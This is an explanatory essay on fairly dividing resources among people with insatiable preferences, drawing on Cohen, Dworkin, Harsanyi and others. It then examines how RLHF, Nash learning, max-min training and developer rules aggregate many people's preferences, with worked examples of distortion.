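Cohen's view requires the agent to find out which tastes people chose. He admitted that this might raise the problem of free will, but thought choice could be a matter of degree. The more someone knew about the likely cost when they took up a taste, the less they can complain about it now. Louis may also be an unusual case. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow, 2006) points out that it seems irrational to choose a taste that will be hard to satisfy. If few people do, nearly everyone with an expensive taste would qualify for help under Cohen's view.

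Whether Cleo's taste counts as expensive depends on how the agent measures welfare. Cohen calls a taste expensive if its holder needs more resources than others to reach a given level of welfare. On the scales used here, 20 units give Cleo a utility of 20, the same as Ana, so her taste isn't expensive, even though she never stops wanting more.

But suppose the agent measures welfare by the fraction of a person's wants that it satisfies. If Cleo wanted 1,000 units, equal welfare would then require the same division as the proportional rule, which gives her 92.6 units. If her wants had no limit, no amount would raise her above zero percent. An agent that tried to compensate her for an unchosen preference would then give her everything and still fall short. Cohen allows other values to limit how far an agent pursues equality, so he could reject this result, but he doesn't say where those limits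 lie.

### Endless wants and endless needs

Suppose we replace Cleo with a patient who has an incurable illness that every extra unit of care relieves a little. The patient's utility function could be the same as Cleo's, yet most people would feel that the patient has a stronger claim.

Scanlon found it odd to compensate believers for the guilt that their religion makes them feel, because they think they ought to feel guilty, even if they didn't choose the religion. In response, Cohen limited compensation to disadvantages that people didn't choose and would choose to be without. Someone who loves an expensive kind of music can still qualify, because they would be glad if it were cheaper. So can someone who wants to build a religious monument, unless their religion requires the monument precisely because it is expensive.

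If each claimant were offered a free pill that would make them content with 20 units, the patient would take it, because it would work by curing the illness. If Cleo wants as many happy lives as possible to exist, she would refuse it, because it would only stop her from caring about the rest. Never having enough is part of what she values, so on Cohen's revised view she has no claim to compensation for it. Someone with an endless craving for a drug might accept the pill, and would then be more like the patient than like Cleo.

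Dworkin also treated cravings as handicaps if people wish they didn't have them. Cohen objected that some people don't reflect enough to form such a wish and may need help just as much. A claimant's willingness to take a pill that removes a craving is therefore stronger evidence that the craving is a handicap than a refusal is evidence that it isn't.

Even if the patient's claim is stronger, it needs a limit, or the "bottomless pit" problem returns and one illness could use up the whole estate. Rawls set special medical needs aside, but Dworkin had a method for limiting them, which Crooked Timber's *Dworkin, death-panels, drug research etc* (2009) describes. He imagined a society that already divides resources fairly, where everyone knows the costs and risks of every medical procedure and nobody knows their own chance of getting any particular illness. For Dworkin, a just health system would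 provide whatever care people would buy for themselves under those conditions.

For example, suppose everyone has 100 units and one person in a hundred will develop the illness. Treatment that restores most of a patient's abilities costs 500 units, so insurance for it costs 5 units per person. Further treatment that adds a few weeks of life costs another 5,000 units, so insurance for that costs another 50 per person. Most people would probably buy the first policy and decline the second, because the second would use up half of what they had to live on. Dworkin thought that almost nobody would buy insurance for life support in a persistent vegetative state, according to Crooked Timber's *Justice in health care* (2004).

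This gives the patient a reason for the limit that doesn't depend on other people's convenience, because the patient would have accepted the limit before knowing who would fall ill. But Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022), a set of course notes, objects that the patient never bought the policy, and that the amount of insurance an average person would buy may not cover a disabled person's food, clothing and housing. The second objection seems more serious, because a patient whose needs are far from average gets a policy designed for somebody else. An agent could respond by guaranteeing those basics separately.

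Dworkin didn't let people insure against turning out like Cleo, because his imaginary buyers know their ambitions but not their handicaps. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* asks why people should be able to insure against blindness but not against expensive tastes. The answer may not matter in Cleo's case, because no premium could pay for a policy that promised to satisfy her completely. People could buy a policy with a fixed payout, but they would have little reason to, since an extra unit does no more for Cleo than for Ben when he has only 40.

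### Malice and counting grass

An agent might also refuse to count some preferences at all. Harsanyi wanted to leave out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, but still count the same person's other preferences. He argued that our obligations to other people come from general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite.

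Harsanyi didn't provide a general test for which preferences to exclude. He mentioned the philosopher Leonard Nelson's earlier distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, noted that Nelson gave no clear criterion for it, and left the problem for another occasion. Without a criterion, an agent could keep excluding preferences that it happened to dislike.

Insatiability doesn't seem to belong on Harsanyi's list. A sadist needs a victim however rich the world is, while Cleo competes with Ana and Ben only because resources are scarce. The wish to have more than one's neighbor is a mixed case. Someone with that wish gains as much from the neighbor losing a unit as from receiving one. An agent could ignore the part that depends on the neighbor's loss, as it would ignore envy, and still count any wish to have more for its own sake.

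Some philosophers also exclude preferences they consider unreasonable. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of someone obsessed with counting every blade of grass on Princeton's lawns. Parfit had discussed this case in 1984, citing Rawls. If well-being consists in satisfying preferences worth having, the grass counter gets little or no well-being from succeeding.

This may be a plausible account of what makes a life go well. It works less well as a rule for dividing resources, because the agent would have to judge which projects are worthwhile. It also wouldn't single out insatiable preferences. The grass counter can finish, because the lawns have a finite number of blades. A wish for as many happy lives as possible can never be fully satisfied, yet few people would call it unreasonable.

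A milder filter is to ask what people would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi called these a person's "true" preferences. This filter would probably rule out some insatiable preferences. For example, someone may keep accumulating money because they wrongly expect the next million to make them content. But the agent would have to scrutinize Ana's and Ben's preferences in the same way, and it couldn't assume that Cleo was confused just because she wanted more.

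People can also have preferences about what others do with their shares. Sen and Williams describe a man who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. They doubt that the strength of the second wish makes it more important, since what she reads is her own business. In an earlier example, Ana disliked Cleo's project so much that a bargain left nearly 790,000 of 800,000 units unused. If the agent ignored Ana's wishes about Cleo's share, it could give Ana 20 units, Ben 60 and Cleo the rest.

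### The same mind in silicon

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two principles in 2014 for comparing humans with digital minds. Both apply to two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if the beings differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

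Suppose the agent gives no digital mind more than 20 units. Ben, who has been getting 40, then has his brain scanned and continues his life as an exact digital emulation. His share would fall by half, although he has the same experiences and still wants 60 units. His interests haven't changed, so the limit is hard to reconcile with the first principle. A limit of 40 units for everyone, human or digital, would avoid this problem.

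Copies raise a similar issue. If Ben makes one exact copy of himself, an agent that gave the original 40 units and the copy nothing would treat them differently because of how they came into existence. If the agent made them share one claimant's place, like the nine Cleos, it would at least treat them alike.

The two principles are fairly weak, because they apply only to minds that match in function and experience. A digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than any human has no human counterpart, so the principles don't determine how much it should get. Shulman and Bostrom accept that different minds may warrant different treatment, but add that this can't justify giving a mind less if the differences make its needs more important.

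People might also defend a cap on digital minds by appealing to community, since most countries do more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners. But digital minds that work as advisers, factory workers or personal assistants could have closer ties to us than human strangers on the other side of the world do. Shulman and Bostrom also urge caution about this argument because people have used similar ones to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

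### Five tests for a limit

These arguments suggest five tests that an agent could apply before limiting what a claimant gets:

1. **The limit holds for every claimant.** Anyone in the same position would face it, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.
2. **It depends on the size of the share, not on what the preference is for.** The agent doesn't rank people's projects.
3. **The agent can state it publicly.** People can check whether the agent has applied it correctly.
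4. **It leaves claimants free to use their shares as they like,** as long as they don't harm others.
5. **Someone who didn't know which preferences they had would accept it.**

Each of the following policies fails at least one test:

| Policy | Test it most clearly fails |
|---|---|
| Digital minds get at most 20 units | 1 |
| Cleo gets 20 units because her project is pointless | 2 |
| The agent lowers Cleo's weight without telling anyone | 3 |
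| Cleo gets 40 units but can't spend them on her project | 4 |
| Cleo gets nothing, and 20 units go unused | 5 |

The second test conflicts with Scanlon's view that food matters more than monuments. An agent that accepts his view needs an exception for urgent needs. It should say in advance which needs are urgent and apply the exception to everyone who has them. Otherwise it could treat any preference it approves of as an urgent need.

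The fifth test is weaker than it looks, because the answer depends on how the imaginary person deals with risk. Suppose they have an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Cleo and want the highest expected satisfaction, as in Harsanyi's theory. If everyone gains 1 per usable unit, their expected satisfaction is 33.3 whether the split is 20, 60 and 20, or 20, 40 and 40, or Cleo gets everything. If Cleo instead gains 2 per unit, it is 66.7 when she gets everything and 46.7 when the split is 20, 40 and 40, so this person would choose capture.

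In Rawls's version, people who don't know their aims choose his principle of putting the least advantaged first. Harsanyi thought it highly irrational to focus on the worst case. But the fifth test rules out some policies whatever a person thinks about risk. Leaving 20 units idle when Cleo could use them is worse for anyone who might turn out to be Cleo, and better for nobody.

The tests can therefore show that a limit is arbitrary, but they don't guarantee that the agent will avoid capture. An agent that has no limits and always maximizes total satisfaction could pass the first four and still give Cleo everything.

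### A monument, an illness and some paperclips

Under a limit of 40 units per claimant, Ana would get the 20 she wants and Ben would get 40. The third claimant could be a religious monument builder, a chronic patient or a paperclip collector.

If the builder's god requires a monument that takes exactly 60 units, his preference is satiable and he is in the same position as Ben. If the god requires the tallest monument possible, his preference is insatiable. He gets 40 units in either case, and he may spend them all on the monument and eat badly. Cohen might give him extra help in the first case, because other people can practice their religions with fewer resources. To pass the second test, the agent would have to offer the same help to people whose nonreligious commitments take as many resources.

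The paperclip collector wants as many paperclips as possible, which many people would find pointless. If the builder gets 40 units for an equally endless project, giving the collector only the 20 that Ana and Ben can't use for that reason would fail the second test. The collector should also get 40, whether it is a person or an AI system, provided it qualifies as a claimant. A thermostat-like machine that makes paperclips but has no interests of its own might not qualify. The agent would have to decide that without considering what the machine makes.

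A limit of 40 for the patient passes the first four tests but may fail the fifth. People who didn't know whether they would fall ill would probably want some insurance. Suppose they would have bought 30 units of treatment. The agent sets those aside first and divides the other 70, giving Ana 20, Ben 25 and the patient 25. The patient ends up with 55 units. Any treatment beyond the first 30 units has to come out of the patient's own 25, even if it would help.

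This exception depends on what the 30 units are for, so the agent has to offer it on the same terms to everyone. The builder would qualify if he developed the same illness. So would a digital mind with a fault that caused the same suffering and loss of abilities, even if an engineer rather than a doctor would repair it.

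## How do AI systems combine many people's preferences today?

Most AI systems that combine people's preferences choose answers rather than divide resources, so nobody receives units the way Ana, Ben and Cleo do. Thousands of people may help train a language model, but the model has one way of responding to a given question. Capture can still happen if one group's preferences determine the response everyone gets.

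### From comparisons to a reward

Standard RLHF has three stages:

1. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers pool their choices.
2. Training gives every response a number, called its reward, and looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.
3. Further training makes the language model give high-reward responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

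The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers X to Y depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

If people choose X over Y 75 percent of the time, the reward gap is log 3, or about 1.1. The third stage, which pushes the model toward high rewards, can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose the original model gives X and Y equally often. With a weak push, the trained model might give X three times as often as Y, matching people's choices. With a push five times as strong, it gives X 243 times as often as Y.

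The 75 percent figure doesn't show how much anyone cares. Everyone might slightly prefer X and pick it three times out of four, or three quarters of people might always pick X while the rest always pick Y because X would badly harm them. Both cases produce the same labels and the same rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that comparisons pooled in this way can't reliably identify the response with the highest total welfare, even when there are only two.

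A person's influence comes mainly from how often and how consistently they answer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are labelers who judge answers by length. Ana is satisfied with 20 lines and Ben with 60, but Cleo always prefers the longer answer. When they compare 80 lines with 100, Cleo picks 100 every time, and Ana and Ben pick at random. The longer answer wins two thirds of the comparisons, so training rewards length without limit.

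That doesn't hurt Ana and Ben if they really are indifferent. But suppose they slightly prefer the shorter answer, because it takes less time to read, and pick it 60 percent of the time. The longer answer still wins 60 percent of comparisons, although two of the three people prefer the shorter one. If Ana and Ben picked the shorter answer every time, it would win, unless Cleo did most of the labeling. If she made three fifths of the comparisons, the longer answer would again win 60 percent.

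However, consistency has a maximum. Out of 100 comparisons, Ana votes for her favorite 60 times and against it 40 times, for a net of 20. Cleo votes for hers every time, for a net of 100, and she couldn't add to that even if she cared a thousand times as much. Like taking the median of people's weights, this limits the influence of anyone who claims enormous stakes, whether or not the claim is true.

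### A voting rule nobody chose

With unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, fitting the rewards ranks responses by their average share of wins, which is the Borda count mentioned earlier. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favors responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

The Borda count also depends on which responses people compare. Suppose three people prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins. If we add Z, a clumsier paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below Y, then Y wins. With two points for each first place and one for each second, Y gets 7 points and X gets 6.

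| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Language models often produce paraphrases like Z. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives each response less weight the more near-copies it has, but someone still has to define what counts as a near-copy.

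Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training and discard the size of the majority. Training then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, so X would come first again. But labelers in the minority on a pair have no influence on its result, even if they make up 49 percent of the labelers.

Real reward models can also get some comparisons backward while fitting most of them well, because they score all responses with one shared set of parameters. A model may even score a response above the one that every labeler chose.

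### How much satisfaction gets lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a trained model can fall short of the best average utility. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average, and a distortion of 5 means that people might get, on average, only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

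In their model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At β = 10, someone who values two responses at 1 and 0 almost always picks the first, while someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 picks the first 73 percent of the time. The table gives the bounds for large β and unlimited data.

| Method | Distortion if training can change the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay near the original |
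|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO) | At least about β, and at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit |

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but it has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning looks for a mixture of responses that, on average, no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote, and it does this without rewards. If people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by equal majorities, it gives each response one third of the time.

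No method can avoid some loss, because populations with very different preferences can produce the same labels. Suppose β is 10 and 31.6 percent of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 68.4 percent value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks A, and the second picks against it 73 percent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another, so all the labels look like coin flips. But A has an average utility of 0.316, while each of the others has 0.068. A method that sees only these labels could hardly do better than guess, and with many responses to choose from, a guess would usually miss A.

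RLHF does worse when it has to stay near the original model. Suppose there are three responses, again with β at 10. Most people value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 4,000 values only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which almost always wins. Because of the rare person who values B, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. If the original model hardly ever gives C, training can't raise C's share much, so it shifts almost all of A's share to B, even though A's average utility is about 400 times B's. The person who values B isn't insatiable and didn't exaggerate, but still determines what the model produces because of which pairs people happened to compare.

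These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. At β = 10, Nash learning guarantees at least a fifth of the best possible average utility, and unrestricted RLHF at least a twenty-fifth. Both guarantees depend on limiting each person's utility to 1. If utilities could go up to 100 and people's choices were just as noisy, the effect would be the same as raising β from 10 to 1,000, and the Nash guarantee would fall to a five-hundredth. If a claimant's utility had no limit, there would be no guarantee.

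More informative questions would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to work out how many people there are of each type. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Counting groups separately

A model can match a population's average preferences and still misrepresent particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80 percent of people prefer option A, and in the other 20 percent do. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50 percent. Developers therefore have to say whose preferences a model should match before they can test whether it does.

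One solution is to give different users different responses. If half of users value only X and the other half only Y, any fixed mixture of the two satisfies people half as much on average as giving each person their favorite. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method that uses what a system knows about its users to serve named groups differently, even if the groups overlap. The method extends the Nash guarantee to every group at once. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

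Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A distortion of 1.08 means a group gets about 93 percent of what the best single mixture of coffees would give it. The method works because one person's coffee doesn't use up another's, so it wouldn't help Ana, Ben and Cleo divide 100 units.

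When groups have to share a response, developers can train a separate reward model for each group and then maximize the lowest of the groups' average rewards. This method, called max-min training, applies Rawls's concern for the worst off to groups of labelers. But each group's reward scale, like any utility scale, has an arbitrary zero. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn in *MPO* that if one group's rewards are lower than everyone else's for every response, that group largely determines the result.

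Suppose two groups rate two responses as follows:

| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Group 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Group 1 much prefers response Y, and group 2 slightly prefers response X. Training counts only the lower of the two groups' rewards, which is always group 2's, so it ignores group 1. If the original model gives both responses equally often and the penalty for changing it has a weight of 1, the trained model gives X 52.5 percent of the time. Adding 10 to both of group 2's rewards wouldn't change any of its choices, but group 1's rewards would then always be lower, and the model would give Y 98 percent of the time.

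Wang and colleagues avoid this by normalizing the rewards first. They subtract from each group's rewards a kind of average over the responses the original model would give:

normalized r = r − β log(average of e^(r/β))

Here β is the weight of the penalty. Any constant added to a group's rewards now cancels out. In the example, the normalized rewards are −3.33 and 0.68 for group 1, and 0.05 and −0.05 for group 2. The model gives Y about 82 percent of the time.

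This method leaves the size of the gaps unchanged, unlike range and variance normalization. If group 2's labelers chose as though their gap were ten times as large, Y's share would fall from 82 to 74 percent. So a group still gets more say if its preferences are stronger or appear to be.

Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO) also reduces the computing needed for max-min training. It starts with a separate model for each goal, raises each model's probability for a response to a power that sets that model's weight, and multiplies the results. A response is therefore likely only if every model with a large weight gives it a reasonable probability. Wang and colleagues tested MPO on goals such as a positive tone and brevity, and found that it did about as well as earlier max-min training, or better, with much less computing.

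### Floors under the total

Max-min training does not help people above the minimum if doing so would lower the minimum at all. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze a milder rule that maximizes total welfare but guarantees each person or group a minimum level. They summarize a model's behavior as a list of numbers, called its impact, that measures how strongly its choices favor each feature of the options. A person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers, measured relative to a model that decides by coin flip. A guaranteed minimum of zero therefore means that nobody is worse off than they would be under coin flips.

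Maximizing total utility with a guaranteed floor for each person is equivalent to maximizing a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide, and Cleo gains 2 utility per unit while Ana and Ben each gain 1. If the agent guarantees Ana a utility of 15 and Ben 30, they get exactly that, and Cleo gets the other 55 units instead of all 100. Counting Ana's and Ben's utility double would make the agent just willing to give them those units, because each unit would then add 2 to the weighted total whoever received it. The guarantees lower the unweighted total from 200 to 155, or by 1 for each unit that goes to Ana or Ben.

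Like leximin, floors would favor Cleo if she gained very little per unit. How well floors prevent capture depends on how high they are and on the scale used to measure them. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors.

They applied the rule to the same four sets of real judgments that they used to test voting:

| Topic | People | Choices per person | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
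| Which patient should get a kidney | 77 in the main checks | About 400 or more | 5 |
| Where a food charity should send donations | 19 | 45 | 7 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | A sample from a survey of millions | 100 to 500 | 20 |
| Which chatbot response is better | 2,387 | At least 20 | 15 |

On the chatbot data, maximizing total welfare left some people worse off than coin flips would have. So did RLHF and a rule that follows a randomly chosen person. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. A few people whose preferences clashed with everyone else's caused most of that drop, and removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. A floor can therefore give a lot of influence to someone who is hard to please.

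The method assumes that utility is linear in the features, so a tenth year of life gained counts as much as the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this assumption with a more flexible model that lets returns increase or diminish. It predicted 89.1 percent of the kidney choices correctly, compared with 87.8 percent for the linear model, and improved predictions for 56 of 77 people. For the other topics, it mostly fitted noise. Assuming linear utility reduced total welfare by between 0.9 and 4 percent, as measured with the flexible model. This suggests that the assumption does little harm over the range of options in these surveys, but it doesn't show that people would keep wanting more of a feature far beyond that range.

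### Who gets the next heart?

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used people's preferences to design a rule for allocating a scarce resource. They described the results of two whole transplant systems and asked which system was better, rather than asking which of two patients should get a heart. The descriptions covered six outcomes, each scaled from 0 to 1. Twenty-six people from academic communities each answered about 40 questions.

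Each person's answers produced a set of weights on the six outcomes. Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each set to add up to 1 and then averaged the sets, so someone who cared ten times as much about everything would have had no extra influence.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
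| Chance of a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short distance from donor to patient | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On average, the weights predicted 76 percent of each person's answers to ten further questions. The average does not show that people disagreed considerably, especially about patients who are hard to match.

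The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximize the weighted sum and tested it in a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 percent of the score possible with perfect foresight. The existing US policy achieved 66 percent, and a simple rule of giving each heart to whoever would gain the most years achieved 92 percent. Compared with that simple rule, the new policy gained about a tenth of a year less life per heart but raised the transplant rate for patients in poor areas from 60.8 to 66.2 percent.

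No patient here resembles Cleo, because one heart is enough for anyone. The outcomes do resemble her, because the weighted sum values every extra year of life as much as the first. Years of life didn't dominate the policy, because a small loss in them allowed large gains in other outcomes. With different trade-offs, the same weights might have let one outcome dominate. The 26 participants were also not competing for hearts, so the study shows how to combine opinions about a fair system, but not how to combine the demands of people who want the resource for themselves.

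These methods differ in whether they divide anything:

| Method | What it decides | Does it divide a finite stock? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, DPO and Nash learning | Which responses a model gives | No |
| Max-min training and MPO | Which responses a model gives | No |
| Total welfare with floors | Which of two options to choose | Only one choice at a time, such as who gets a kidney |
| Heart-transplant policy | Which patient gets each heart | Yes |

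### Developers' written rules

Developers also write rules about whose wishes a model should follow once people are using it. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists three kinds of party that can give Claude instructions: Anthropic, operators (who build products on the model), and users. Claude should give them different levels of trust, roughly in that order. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also consider people who can't give it instructions. For example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing their interests.

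The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec use a stricter ranking, in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Limits on harm are the main protection for third parties.

Both documents determine whose instructions prevail, but neither gives a formula for dividing a stock among people of the same rank. Rank depends on role, so a user can't gain rank by asking for more. But if Ana, Ben and Cleo are all users, the ranking doesn't determine how many units each gets. Anthropic's constitution lets the operator decide this. An operator can tell Claude that one user is in charge of a project's design and another of its resources, much as a company would. If the operator puts Cleo in charge of resources, she could get all 100 units because of her role, whether or not she is insatiable.
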